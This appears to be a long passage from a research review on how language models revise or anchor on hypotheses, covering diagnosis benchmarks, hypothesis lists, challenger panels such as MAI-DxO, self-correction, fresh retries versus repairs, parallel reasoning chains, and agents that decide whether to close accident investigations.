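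Models can also ask for too much evidence. In October 2026, Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, gave three models the records of 50 synthetic patients, each with 25%, 50%, 75% and all of the evidence. The models could diagnose, ask for one more item or refer the patient to a clinician, and they did not know how much evidence remained. In 137 of the 200 situations, at least two of the models chose different actions. With the full record, Gemini 3.7 Flash diagnosed 92% of patients, while Qwen 3.8 27B asked for more evidence for 50%, although none remained. Those requests may still have been reasonable, because the patients came from DDXPlus, the dataset behind *MedEinst*, in which even a complete record can leave two diagnoses almost tied.

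Yang and Wu also tested whether the information Qwen requested was useful. Qwen made a diagnosis in 68% of cases after receiving the item it requested, compared with 57% after receiving a random item from the same record. The difference was of borderline statistical significance, and receiving the requested item did not reliably increase the number of correct diagnoses.

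## Asking a model to list rival hypotheses

The simplest forcing strategy for a language model is an instruction to name alternatives before it answers. In the Berlin checklist experiment, students had to think of the right diagnosis and then choose it, and a prompt to write down alternatives made little difference to their accuracy. A model that lists hypotheses faces the same two steps, and if more evidence arrives, it must also discard the hypotheses that no longer fit.

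### Requests that turn out to mean something else

Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, tested whether models can abandon an outdated interpretation. In each task, a user makes an ambiguous request and then clarifies it. For example, the user asks for help polishing a memo for tomorrow's review. The model interprets "review" as a board meeting and writes a confident executive summary. The user then explains that the memo is for engineers who want to know why a launch failed. If the model merely adds the causes of the failure to its first draft, the memo may still read like an attempt to impress the board.

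The main set had 290 tasks in writing, planning and coding. An answer succeeded if it satisfied the clarified request. Lin and colleagues also scored contamination (how much of the abandoned interpretation remained in the final answer). They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, and Gemini 2.5 Pro graded all the answers, including its own.

Both models did better when the clarified version came first. Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 50% of tasks in that order and 43% when the ambiguous version came first. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 55% and 46%. An ambiguous start hurt coding most, with a success rate of 24%, compared with 69% for writing. Lin and colleagues suggest that an early assumption in a program affects its whole structure, whereas a writer can correct the tone of a memo sentence by sentence.

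However, the models also failed often when they received the full request at the start and so had no earlier interpretation to abandon. In that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in only 54% of tasks and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 62%. A low success rate on these tasks is therefore not, by itself, evidence that a model kept its first interpretation.

### One, three and five hypotheses

In a further experiment, the models had to maintain one, three or five hypotheses about what the user wanted.

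| Hypotheses maintained (September 2026) | Success rate of Gemini 2.5 Pro | Success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| One | 4.7% | 22.6% |
| Three | 10.7% | 5.8% |
| Five | 19.1% | 5.0% |

Listing more hypotheses helped Gemini 2.5 Pro but hurt Gemini 2.5 Flash. The two models' average success rate was about 14% with one hypothesis, 8% with three and 12% with five.

Lin and colleagues conclude that a model can list hypotheses without keeping track of them. It also has to update the list, weigh the entries against each other and remove those that the clarification rules out. If "board meeting" stays on the list after the user has mentioned the engineers, it can still influence the memo. The contamination scores seem to support this, averaging 1.03 when models listed several hypotheses and 0.18 when they had only the conversation to work from. But an answer that includes its list of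 hypotheses will mention the abandoned one, and the grader may have counted that as contamination.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish that the longer lists needed a discarding step. Lin and colleagues didn't test the same list with an instruction to remove whatever the clarification ruled out. They did test an instruction to discard earlier assumptions, but without a list.

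The success rates themselves are also hard to explain. Given only the conversation, the models succeeded in 43.2% of tasks, about twice the best rate in the table. Maintaining even a single hypothesis apparently greatly reduced success, although a similar method, in which the model kept a record of one current interpretation, had a success rate of 44.6%. Something else about the prompt, such as the output format it required, may have interfered with the tasks. Lin and colleagues do not give the prompt, the number of trials or the margins of error for this experiment.

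Most failures probably had another cause, so a better way of discarding hypotheses could not have corrected them. When the models had only the conversation to work from, they changed their answers after 90.7% of clarifications, yet fewer than half of the final answers succeeded.

Lists did slightly better in a small test of how models respond to ambiguous requests before any clarification. When Gemini models answered directly, they committed to a wrong interpretation 40.0% of the time. Listing their assumptions first reduced this to 27.3%, and asking the user a question first reduced it to zero. A list can include several meanings of a word such as "review", but only the user knows which one they meant.

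### Whether failing models consider the right answer

A longer list helps most when a model would otherwise never generate the right answer. If the model already generates the right answer but rejects it, it needs to weigh the evidence better, and extra hypotheses may only distract it.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, November 2026) provides some evidence about which of these happens. The benchmark combines 27 datasets in which a model must explain incomplete evidence, including medical cases, detective stories and software failures. For three models (GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemma 4 31B), another language model marked each step of the written reasoning in which the right answer was under consideration. It marked 36% of steps when the final answer was right and 16% when it was wrong.

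The 16% does not show how often failing models overlooked the right answer. If 100 failed chains of thought of equal length all discuss the right answer in about one step out of six, the model considered it every time and chose something else. If 16 discuss it in every step and the other 84 never mention it, the model usually never thought of it. Both cases give 16%, but a longer list of hypotheses would be far more useful in the second. Salimi and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong answer alone doesn't show which kind of failure occurred, and they found examples of both. Part of the gap between 36% and 16% is also unavoidable, because a model usually has to discuss the right answer to reach it.

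One example is a detective story in which someone stabs a customer, Louis, in the fitting room of a department store. Another customer, Ed, leaves the fitting room before 10:25. A salesman last sees Louis alive at 10:36. Justin enters the fitting room at 10:45 and leaves the department at 11:04 without buying anything. GPT-5.6 Luna's written reasoning went through these times and described Justin, the murderer, as a likely suspect, but never used the times to rule anyone out. Its final answer was Ed. A longer list of suspects could not have helped, because the question already named all four.

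Other measurements also suggest that failing models do not simply have too few hypotheses. On tasks without answer options, 70% of failed chains raised meaningfully different hypotheses, compared with 59% of successful ones. Successful chains used more of the observations (72% against 61%) and made more comparisons per possible pair of hypotheses (0.62 against 0.52). The last difference may partly be arithmetic, since three hypotheses form 3 pairs and six form 15, so a model with more hypotheses needs many more comparisons to get the same score. Hard questions may also cause both more hypotheses and more wrong answers.

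There is also evidence on the other side. Two of the datasets, both about everyday events, each have one version where the model chooses an explanation and another where it writes one. Models averaged 84.5% and 82.8% accuracy when choosing, but 38.2% and 47.5% when writing. They apparently recognise many explanations that they would not have produced themselves.

The true difference is smaller than these figures suggest. The multiple-choice questions have two options, so guessing would score 50%, and a written explanation counted as correct only if it matched a reference answer, even if others were plausible. The lists were also supplied by someone else, as in Berlin, whereas a model that writes its own list can include only what it can produce.

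Choosing from a list also becomes harder when more than one entry may be correct. When Salimi and colleagues allowed models to select several explanations, average accuracy fell by 10.6 percentage points. The drop was about 4 points for Qwen 3.5 27B but 28 for the much smaller Qwen 3.5 2B. Some drop is expected because models had to select exactly the right set, but both models were scored the same way. Gemini 2.5 Flash may have done worse with five hypotheses because it is less capable than Gemini 2.5 Pro and could not handle so many, but a comparison of two models cannot confirm this.

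### Hypotheses that never change

One part of *AbductionBench* gives a model information about a series of cyberattacks in four to six batches and asks it, after each batch, to name the hacking group it thinks is responsible. In 78.5% of 400 runs, the model named the same group every time. It changed from a wrong first answer to a right final one in only seven runs, and from right to wrong in two.

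Salimi and colleagues interpret this as anchoring, but other explanations are possible. The first batch probably contained the group's profile and motivation, which may be the most informative evidence. A model with no learned information about the responsible group also cannot name it, however much evidence it receives. The researchers turned off the models' built-in reasoning, or set it to the minimum for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which may have made the models less likely to revise their answers. They also asked for a single name after each batch, so the experiment does not show whether a running list would have kept other groups under consideration.

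Qwen 3.5 2B changed its answer in 48% of its runs and never named the right group, so more frequent revision would not necessarily have helped.

### Prompts to weigh each candidate first

Doctors who use a differential-first approach list the possible diagnoses and compare them before choosing. *AbductionBench* comes close to testing this in models. Salimi and colleagues gave each question once with a prompt for a direct answer and once with a prompt for written reasoning. In their published examples, the reasoning prompt also includes an instruction to consider whether each candidate explains all of the evidence or only part of it.

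| Accuracy (November 2026) | Direct answer | With written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis from medical case reports: GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Diagnosis from medical case reports: Gemini 3.8 Flash | 54.4% | 60.7% |
| Diagnosis from medical case reports: Gemma 4 31B | 49.3% | 54.0% |
| Mechanisms in materials science: GPT-5.6 Luna | 76.7% | 64.7% |

The reasoning prompt helped all three models with the medical cases, where they had to connect findings to a diagnosis. It often hurt when they had to propose a new hypothesis. In materials science, for example, GPT-5.6 Luna's accuracy fell by 12 points. Each model answered only 50 questions per dataset, three times each, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

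This comparison cannot show how much of the effect comes from comparing candidates, because the same prompt also included an instruction to reason step by step. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to give both groups a step-by-step reasoning prompt and tell only one group to compare the candidates.

### A panel with an assigned challenger

A model might be less likely to stick with its leading hypothesis if it had to argue against it. Microsoft's MAI-DxO assigns this job to one member of a simulated panel of doctors. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested the system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. Each case begins with a few sentences about the patient. The system must then ask questions and order tests, and a separate model reveals each finding only on request.

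A single language model plays all five members of the panel. In the invented example with diseases A, B and C, the first round might go like this:

1. **Dr. Hypothesis** lists the three most likely diagnoses with their probabilities: A at 0.70, B at 0.20 and C at 0.10.
2. **Dr. Test-Chooser** picks up to three tests that best distinguish them, such as the cheap test.
3. **Dr. Challenger** looks for findings that contradict A and proposes a test that could prove it wrong.
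4. **Dr. Stewardship** suggests cheaper ways to get the same information and rejects expensive tests that are unlikely to help.
5. **Dr. Checklist** makes sure that the test names are valid and the panel's reasoning is consistent.

The panel then agrees to ask questions, order tests or, if it is certain enough, give a diagnosis. If it orders the cheap test and the result is positive, B starts the next round in the lead at 0.55.

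The challenger is redundant in this example because the test-chooser would already have ordered the test that overturns A. The challenger makes a difference only if it identifies something the other roles miss. The same model plays every role, so the challenger cannot add knowledge that the others lack.

| System (2025) | Correct diagnosis | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
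| o3 with the panel | 81.9% | $4,735 |
| o3 with the panel, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| o3 with several panels combined | 85.5% | $7,184 |

With o3, the panel solved about ten more of the 304 cases than the model alone, but the difference was not statistically significant. The cost saving was much clearer. Combining several panels raised accuracy significantly over o3 alone, but they were not compared with several o3 attempts combined in the same way, so the benefit may have come from trying more than once.

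Weaker models gained more. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points, and the gain was significant for every model except o3 and o4-mini, two of OpenAI's reasoning models. Reasoning models may already do much of what the panel requires. The models working alone had only a short prompt, so some of the gain may come from more detailed instructions.

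Nori and colleagues tested five versions of MAI-DxO, but none removed only the challenger from the panel. They credit the challenger based on their own reading of cases in which the panel and o3 disagreed. They report that in these cases the panel often looked for evidence against its leading diagnosis and changed direction, while o3 seemed to anchor on its first impression.

The case the paper describes in detail supports the list more than the challenger. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitizer. Working alone, o3 settled on antibiotic poisoning, ordered a brain scan and other expensive tests, and got the diagnosis wrong at a cost of $3,431. In the panel's first round, Dr. Hypothesis raised the possibility of a poison from within the hospital. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitizer, and he admitted drinking it. A single set of laboratory tests then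 confirmed the diagnosis, bringing the total cost to $795.

A good first question may matter more generally. In the interactive tasks in *AbductionBench*, runs that opened with a relevant question or test ended with the right answer 39.7% of the time, compared with 16.6% for other runs. But a model that understands a case better will probably ask better questions and give better answers.

The benchmark also cannot show whether a challenger leads to over-searching, because every patient has a serious or unusual disease. Nori and colleagues note that they could not measure false positives. The lower costs suggest that the panel did not order needless tests overall, but that may be due to Dr. Stewardship.

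A peer-reviewed version of the research appeared in *Science* on 22 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports accuracy of 83% on the complex cases, close to the 2025 results, and 80% on a separate set from emergency departments. According to IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, doctors who could look things up got 36% of the complex cases right. These doctors were generalists, though, and specialists would normally handle such patients.

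The same report attributes much of the system's improvement to stronger underlying models, though the panel also contributed. The best results came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Begeek's *DxO* (2026), a French report, adds that the panel's gains were limited in emergencies. None of these comparisons isolates the challenger from the rest of the panel. Microsoft plans to test the system at a Boston hospital, which could show whether it helps real patients.

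### A debate between an angel and a devil

Lv, Tu and colleagues came somewhat closer to testing dissent in *Thinking Like a Clinician* (April 2026). Their system, DxChain, works in three phases. It first summarises the patient's acute symptoms, long-term conditions and risk factors. It then plans tests and writes down the result it expects from each, so that a surprising result makes it reconsider. In the last phase, a judge marks each proposed diagnosis as confident, ambiguous or incorrect. For the ambiguous ones, an "angel" collects supporting evidence and a "devil" looks for contrary evidence, faulty logic and overlooked alternatives. The judge then keeps, changes or removes the diagnosis.

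The team added the phases one at a time, using GPT-4.1 mini and the records of 1,000 heart patients. Each patient had many diagnoses, so the team measured both the accuracy of the main diagnosis and the quality of the full list. They scored the list with F1, which rises when the model finds recorded diagnoses and falls when it adds others.

| Version of DxChain (April 2026) | Main diagnosis right | List score (F1) |
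|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini alone | 74.1% | 32.0 |
| With the patient summary | 75.4% | 39.0 |
| With planning as well | 86.7% | 44.5 |
| With the judge and debate as well | 86.3% | 47.5 |

The debate phase did not improve the main diagnosis. The drop of 0.4 points amounts to four patients in a single run and is probably chance. Nearly all the gain came with the planning phase, which also introduced searches and specialist agents.

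The debate phase did improve the full list, but the devil may not have caused the improvement. The same phase also introduced the judge and the angel, and ended by rewriting the diagnoses in standard medical terms. The rewriting alone could have raised the F1 score, which depends on how closely the wording matches the recorded diagnoses. To isolate the devil's effect, the team would have had to remove only the devil from the phase.

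Lv and colleagues also ran four other systems in which several agents share or discuss a case. They tested each with two models, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 nano, on heart patients and on patients with abdominal disease. In 12 of these 16 comparisons, the system got the main diagnosis right less often than the underlying model did alone. MDAgents, which uses teams of simulated clinicians, had the largest drop. Its accuracy with GPT-4.1 mini on the abdominal cases was 69%, compared with 89% for the model alone.

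## Asking a model to reconsider, or to start again

The closest equivalent of a diagnostic time-out for a language model is an instruction to check its answer before finishing. Unlike a doctor, a model can also start again with no memory of its first attempt, so researchers can compare rechecking with starting over.

In 2023, Huang and colleagues reported that models rarely corrected their own reasoning without outside feedback, a finding that Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) still cite in *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*. In 2025, Muennighoff and colleagues introduced budget forcing, which controls how long a reasoning model thinks. According to *Boosting Accuracy and Efficiency of Budget Forcing in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the software inserts an end marker to cut the reasoning short, or appends the word "Wait" to prolong it.

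Later tests of "Wait" had mixed results. *The Markovian Thinker* (2025) reports that "Wait" lengthened the reasoning of models trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1 from about 17,000 to 25,000 tokens, while their accuracy steadily fell. In *Certainty-Guided Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), budget forcing made little difference to a DeepSeek model with 14 billion parameters and sometimes harmed one with 70 billion. *Learning a Continue-Thinking Token for Enhanced Test-Time Scaling* (2025) reports improvements on only some sets of questions.

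### Fresh attempts and repairs

When a coding model writes a program that fails its tests, developers often show it the program and the test results and ask for a repair. Studies of this practice usually compare it with not retrying, so they cannot separate the value of the feedback from that of another try. Verma's *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (July 2026) separated the two using 378 short programming tasks and three sizes of Qwen2.5-Coder.

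Each model first wrote one program per task. If the program failed, the model had up to eight retries, under one of four conditions:

- **Fresh attempt:** the model saw only the original task.
- **Bare notice:** it also saw its failed program and a statement that the program was wrong.
- **Test output:** it saw the failed program, an input on which it failed, the expected result and the actual one.
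- **Reflection:** it saw the same test output, with an instruction to explain the failure in words before rewriting the program.

| Tasks solved within eight retries (July 2026) | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion | Output tokens, smallest model | Output tokens, largest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 74.9% | 77.8% | 82.0% | 63,000 | 49,000 |
| Bare notice | 68.8% | 70.9% | 80.2% | 90,000 | 59,000 |
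| Test output | 68.8% | 73.5% | 81.0% | 129,000 | 55,000 |
| Reflection | 68.8% | 74.3% | 82.8% | 345,000 | 122,000 |

With the smallest model, reflection solved 6.1 percentage points fewer tasks than fresh attempts and used more than five times as much output. With the largest, reflection used 2.5 times as much output and solved 0.8 points more tasks, a difference of three tasks that could easily be chance. The test output was not significantly better than the bare notice at any model size.

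Whether test output seems to help depends on the comparison. The smallest model solved 56.6% of tasks on its first try and 12.2 points more with test output, but fresh attempts without any feedback added 18.3 points.

Verma attributes the difference to anchoring, meaning that a failed program in the prompt makes the model more likely to write a similar one. When the models saw their failed program, 33% to 68% of retries were nearly identical to the previous attempt, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Seeing the program raised average similarity by 0.30 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Reflection lowered it by only 0.04 to 0.12 compared with test output alone, so the new programs still resembled the old ones.

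A longer prompt might also distract a small model, whatever the prompt contains. To test this, Verma added two solved examples from other tasks to the prompt and found no significant effect. The test used first attempts rather than retries, so it is not an exact check, but it suggests that prompt length was not the main problem.

The penalty for seeing a failed program was smaller in better models. With a bare notice, it was 13.8 points for a small DeepSeek-Coder model that solved 20% of tasks on its first try, and 1.9 points for the largest Qwen model, which solved 71%. Verma concludes that anchoring does less harm when the first attempt is better. But part of this trend arises because a model can lose points only on tasks it failed at first, and weak models fail more of them. As a share of those failed tasks, the penalty seems to shrink only in the two strongest of the six setups tested,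 where it was 11% and, in the strongest, 7%, compared with 14% to 18% in the other four.

This limits what the experiment implies for today's leading models, which are far more capable than the models tested. They may write first attempts worth repairing and make better use of test output. The tasks were also single functions, and starting again on a large program would throw away much more good work.

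The scoring also favoured fresh attempts. A task counted as solved if any retry passed the tests, which rewards variety, and retrying could stop once one passed. Eight fresh attempts at a diagnosis would give eight answers, with no equivalent test for choosing between them.

### What a second look changes

Reasoning models often check their answers without being told to. In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied what this checking achieves by collecting 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight models on five sets of maths problems. They used another language model to mark each point where a chain stated an answer, and counted everything after the first answer as reflection.

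More than 90% of reflections either kept the same answer or changed it without affecting whether it was correct, and in most models fewer than 2% turned a wrong answer into a right one. The table gives averages over the five sets for four of the models.

| Model (October 2025) | First answer right | Final answer right | Tokens up to first answer | Tokens after it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025 version) | 89.1% | 90.6% | 7,189 | 3,114 |
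| Magistral Small | 82.0% | 85.0% | 9,465 | 6,477 |
| Qwen3-8B | 81.2% | 84.7% | 7,918 | 3,305 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 79.3% | 82.4% | 3,763 | 1,005 |

The 2% figure understates how useful reflection was, because most first answers were right and left nothing to correct. Qwen3-8B's error rate fell from 18.8% on first answers to 15.3% on final answers, a net reduction of nearly a fifth. Whether that justifies 3,305 tokens per problem depends on how serious a mistake would be. On one set of problems, however, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell slightly after its first answer, from 96.4% to 95.8%.

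*Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen3-8B, where 85% to 95% of rechecks only confirmed earlier reasoning. In *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models*, Hu, Gu and colleagues (2026) describe a disagreement among researchers over whether reflection stops reasoning from collapsing or is superficial. They suggest that both views may be partly right, because training on text that contains reflection improves a model's first answers even if the reflection rarely changes them.

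*Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, December 2025) found even fewer useful corrections. It examined what DeepSeek-R1 (the January 2025 version) and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, did after producing an answer to a maths problem. DeepSeek-R1 turned five wrong answers into right ones, all by correcting the format. QwQ corrected none and changed three right answers to wrong ones.

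Most of these checks repeated the earlier working. Chen and colleagues give a rarer example of a check that helped. While solving a geometry problem, the model calculated an area of 81 for a whole triangle, although the problem gave 288 for only part of it. The model traced the contradiction to its use of coordinates meant only for drawing the diagram, which showed what needed to change, and it started over.

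The team then tried to produce this kind of reflection deliberately. They took 62 cases in which one of the two models had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut off the reasoning just after that answer, and added instructions and examples. These directed the model to find the cause of its mistake, consider what would have happened if it had acted differently, and adjust its strategy. The models then solved 43 of the 62 problems (69%).

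This is a much better result, but the experiment had no control group that simply tried again, and the coding experiment shows how much another try alone can achieve. The experiment also used only answers known to be wrong, 62 in all, so it could not show how often the same instructions would make a right answer wrong.

That omission matters most for accurate models. In the same study, DeepSeek-R1 solved 87% of problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. If richer reflection corrected 69% of the remaining 13%, accuracy would rise by nine points, but the gain would disappear if reflection also made just over a tenth of the right answers wrong. On an easier set, where the model solved 96%, making 3% of the right answers wrong would cancel the gain.

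A better model's remaining errors may also be harder to correct. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (January 2026), a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time corrected 16.7% of its errors, while GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% and a Claude model 29.1%. When GPT-3.5 and Claude were first prompted to locate the error and then given their own answer as a hint, their correction rates fell to 15.5% and 12.8%. The hints may have pointed to the wrong place, or they may have anchored the models to the faulty reasoning.

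Asking a model to reconsider can itself suggest that its answer is wrong. To avoid this, the prompt in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) tells a critic not to assume that the answer is right or wrong, and to report an error only if it can identify a specific mistake. *Reinforcing Step-level Reasoning for Effective Self-Correction in LLMs* (August 2026) found that some methods made models correct themselves often but left them less accurate than methods that made them correct themselves more selectively.

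More recent methods are designed to interrupt a model only when something seems to have gone wrong. In *Catch It Where It Happens* (November 2026), a detector looked for errors while the model was reasoning and prompted a correction when it found one. Accuracy rose from 62.4% to 68.0% for Qwen3-30B, from 45.2% to 48.2% for Gemma-4-12B and from 23.4% to 24.8% for Qwen3-4B, with only 6% to 7% more tokens. The improvement came from the answers the detector had flagged, and the others hardly changed.

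The newer reasoning model MiniMax-M2 may also check itself more effectively. Chen and colleagues found that self-checking was more common in its correct chains than in its wrong ones, which was not true of the earlier models. This does not prove that the checks made the answers right.

### Prompts to look for a hidden requirement

A more specific prompt can direct the model to something it tends to overlook. Li and colleagues tested this on 100 everyday scenarios in which an obvious cue suggests one answer, but an unstated requirement makes it impractical. In one, the car wash question that Jo also used, the unstated requirement is that the car has to be at the car wash.

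Each scenario had a paired version that kept the cue but removed the requirement. In the car wash scenario, for example, the car might already be there and the owner only has to collect it, so walking is sensible. A model that always recommends driving would get the original right and the paired version wrong.

The study uses three measures:

- **Conservative bias index (CBI):** accuracy when the requirement applies minus accuracy when it does not. A high value means that the model tends to assume a requirement whether or not there is one.
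- **ActiveGain:** how much a prompt raises accuracy when the requirement applies.
- **PairHarm:** the damage that the same prompt does to the paired cases. The paper defines it as the rise in CBI, but the published numbers match the fall in accuracy on the paired cases. (The rise in CBI is that fall plus ActiveGain.)

In May 2026, the team gave ten models four prompts. They asked for step-by-step reasoning in the first, a list of preconditions in the second and a breakdown of the goal into parts in the third. In the fourth, they told the model to imagine that the obvious resource was missing. The table gives average changes in percentage points, and the last column is calculated from the other two.

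| Prompt (May 2026) | Requirement applies (ActiveGain) | Requirement removed | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason step by step | +1.2 | −47.5 | −23.2 |
| List preconditions | +4.3 | −42.3 | −19.0 |
| Break down the goal | +3.4 | −45.8 | −21.2 |
| Imagine the resource missing | +2.0 | −43.6 | −20.8 |

Listing preconditions had the best balance of gains and losses, but it would still improve overall accuracy only if the requirement applied in more than 91% of cases. With GPT-5.4, accuracy rose 8.4 points where the requirement applied and fell 44.7 points where it did not. Testing only cases where it applied would have made the strategy look successful. By contrast, the safety rule for medical questions prevented many false answers for each right answer lost in most models.

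Li and colleagues explain the harm by looking at what the models wrote. The special prompts raised the share of responses that mentioned the requirement from 30–50% to 84–96%, whether or not it applied, and the models then usually gave the answer it implied. The prompts made the models consider the requirement but did not help them judge whether it was relevant. A doctor who considers a blood clot in every breathless patient has the same problem if they cannot tell which patients need a scan.

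However, the losses are suspiciously large. In a related test of four models, CBI rose sharply with a thinking budget of only 256 tokens, then barely changed as the budget grew to 16,384. DeepSeek-R1's CBI rose from 0.09 to 0.66, although as a reasoning model it would already have been thinking before it answered. Something else about the test may therefore have changed. Qwen3-32B graded every response and may have misgraded answers that discussed the requirement at length. The direction of the effect is plausible, but its size needs checking with another grader.

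### Several chains at once

Another way to avoid anchoring is to generate several chains of thought independently and combine their answers. The case for this depends on how much a bad start reduces final accuracy. In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) forced small reasoning models to answer after their first step, which they defined as everything before the word "Alternatively". With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, final accuracy was about 40% lower when this early answer was wrong.

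Hard questions can cause both early and late errors, so the team also planted mistakes. They took a correct solution, deleted the sentences that stated the answer, and changed any remaining mention of it by 1 or 10. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B was right 28.5% of the time when its chain began with the altered solution and 94.8% when it began with the unaltered one. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 37.0% and 71.4%. The planted text looked like a finished solution, so the models may have been unusually likely to rely on it.

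In *ParaThinker*, Wen, Su and colleagues (2025) had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B continue from the first 100 to 1,600 tokens of its own reasoning chains that had ended in a wrong answer. The longer this opening was, the less often the model recovered. They call the effect "tunnel vision" and trained a system, also called ParaThinker, to avoid it.

ParaThinker starts each chain with a different special token, which encourages the chains to take different approaches. While running, each chain has access only to the question and its own text. When one chain finishes, the system stops the rest and writes a final answer based on all the chains. Majority voting, a simpler method, runs the chains separately and picks the most common final answer. The table shows average accuracy over four sets of maths problems.

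| Method (September 2025) | 1.5-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| One chain, up to 16,000 tokens | 49.2% | 67.4% |
| One chain, up to 128,000 tokens | 49.8% | 68.9% |
| Eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens, majority vote | 60.4% | 76.4% |
| Eight chains of up to 16,000 tokens, ParaThinker | 63.2% | 77.0% |

Eight chains did much better than one chain with the same total limit, and voting accounted for most of the improvement. ParaThinker's extra step added 2.8 points in the smaller model and 0.6 in the larger. That step could matter more for tasks such as writing a report, which have no short answer to vote on, but the team had not yet tested it on those.

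The comparison is less equal than the limits suggest, because a chain may stop long before reaching its limit. Kang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B used an average of about 8,400 tokens on the 2024 AIME problems. Most single chains would therefore have left most of the 128,000 tokens unused, while eight chains would have used several times as many tokens as one. The results show that extra computation helps when it is used for separate attempts, but they don't show that separate attempts work better than a single chain given the same amount of computation.

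Generating several separate chains need not take much longer than generating one, because a computer can run them at the same time. Wen and colleagues found that generating 16 took less than twice as long. Developers can also save computation by abandoning weak chains early. Liao and colleagues generated 64 short openings, used another model to score them and continued only the most promising. This matched the accuracy of a vote among 64 full chains with up to 70% less computation.

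Voting works when wrong attempts scatter over different answers and the right answer is the most common one. It cannot help when most attempts make the same mistake. Qwen3-8B, for example, nearly always recommended walking to the car wash.

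## Investigation agents that must decide whether to close a case

Rechecking and voting use only the evidence a model already has. An investigator must also decide whether to gather more, and sometimes has to accept that the evidence does not establish a cause. In *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (October 2026), Bi, Wang and Ma tested this decision with Nautil, a set of 731 cases about transport and chemical accidents, vehicle defects and server faults.

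The model receives a question about the cause, a short summary, a few pieces of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the rest. The median case has 115 pieces of evidence. On each turn, the model writes a note about its hypotheses and can request up to 12 more pieces. Within 15 turns, it must either close the case and state a cause, or leave it open and name what is missing. It can close a case prematurely by ending its search too soon or by claiming more than the evidence supports.

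For accidents and vehicle defects, the right decision depends on the official report. A case should close if the investigators determined the cause. If they established an event, such as a loss of engine power, but not its cause, the case should stay open.

### A plane that would not climb

In one test case, a small plane twice failed to climb. On the third attempt it rose about 20 feet and hit trees. *Aviation Accident Summary ERA16LA220* reproduces the official report on what appears to be the same accident, in New Hampshire in June 2016. The plane was within its weight limit, its fuel was clean and the weather did not favour ice in the carburettor.

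A mechanic later measured compression below 50 psi in one cylinder and about 75 psi in the others. Low compression weakens an engine and could explain the accident, but the mechanic worked on the plane and ran the test without the required supervision, so the reading may not reflect the engine's condition during the takeoff. Investigators could not reach the mechanic afterwards and had no maintenance records. They attributed the accident to a partial loss of engine power "for undetermined reasons". The NTSB, the US agency that investigates such accidents, reached the same finding about another plane that had spent 24 hours under water, which may have removed evidence.

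Qwen3.5-9B treated the low compression reading as a serious engine defect and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the cause could not be determined, but closed the case anyway. Nautil-SFT, a version of Qwen3.5-9B that Bi and colleagues trained on example investigations, left the case open, writing that the unsupervised test did not establish an engine failure during this flight.

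Gemini's answer was close to the official one. The NTSB lists the unexplained loss of power as the "probable cause", so closing the case at that level is not absurd. Nautil-SFT had learned from hundreds of examples when a case counts as closed, while Gemini had only the prompt, so some of the difference between them may come from different criteria for closing a case.

### Three ways to test the decision

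Closure accuracy measures how often a model correctly decides whether to close a case. Balanced accuracy averages its accuracy on cases that should be closed and its accuracy on cases that should stay open. An answer with no decision counts as wrong.

A model might make the right decision without relying on the evidence. To check for this, Bi and colleagues took cases that should close and removed the evidence behind the conclusion. They also made a control version of each case by removing the same number of other items. A model that follows the evidence should close only the control version, while a model that is just more cautious with short files should treat both versions alike.

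Finally, OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol judged each answer with a checklist. It checked whether the cause was right, whether the answer considered alternatives, and whether it presented as established what the evidence only suggested. For open cases, it also checked whether the model had named the missing evidence.

### What the source of a case gives away

The main test set has 64 cases from three kinds of source. An agent can do well on them without using any evidence by closing every case from the transport and chemical-safety boards and leaving all the others open.

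| Source | Should close | Should stay open | Rule's decision | Rule correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport and chemical-safety boards | 18 | 5 | Close | 18 of 23 |
| NTSB aviation reports | 3 | 18 | Leave open | 18 of 21 |
| US vehicle-defect investigations | 2 | 18 | Leave open | 18 of 20 |

The rule closes 18 of the 23 cases that should close (78.3%) and leaves open 36 of the 41 that should stay open (87.8%), for a balanced accuracy of 83.0%. The best model that Bi and colleagues trained scored 83.3%. That score alone cannot show whether the model weighed the evidence or learned that cases about small planes usually stay open. Although the source is not listed in the files, a model could often infer it from the subject, and possibly from the length. The median board case has 173 pieces of evidence, compared with about 25 for each of the other two sources.

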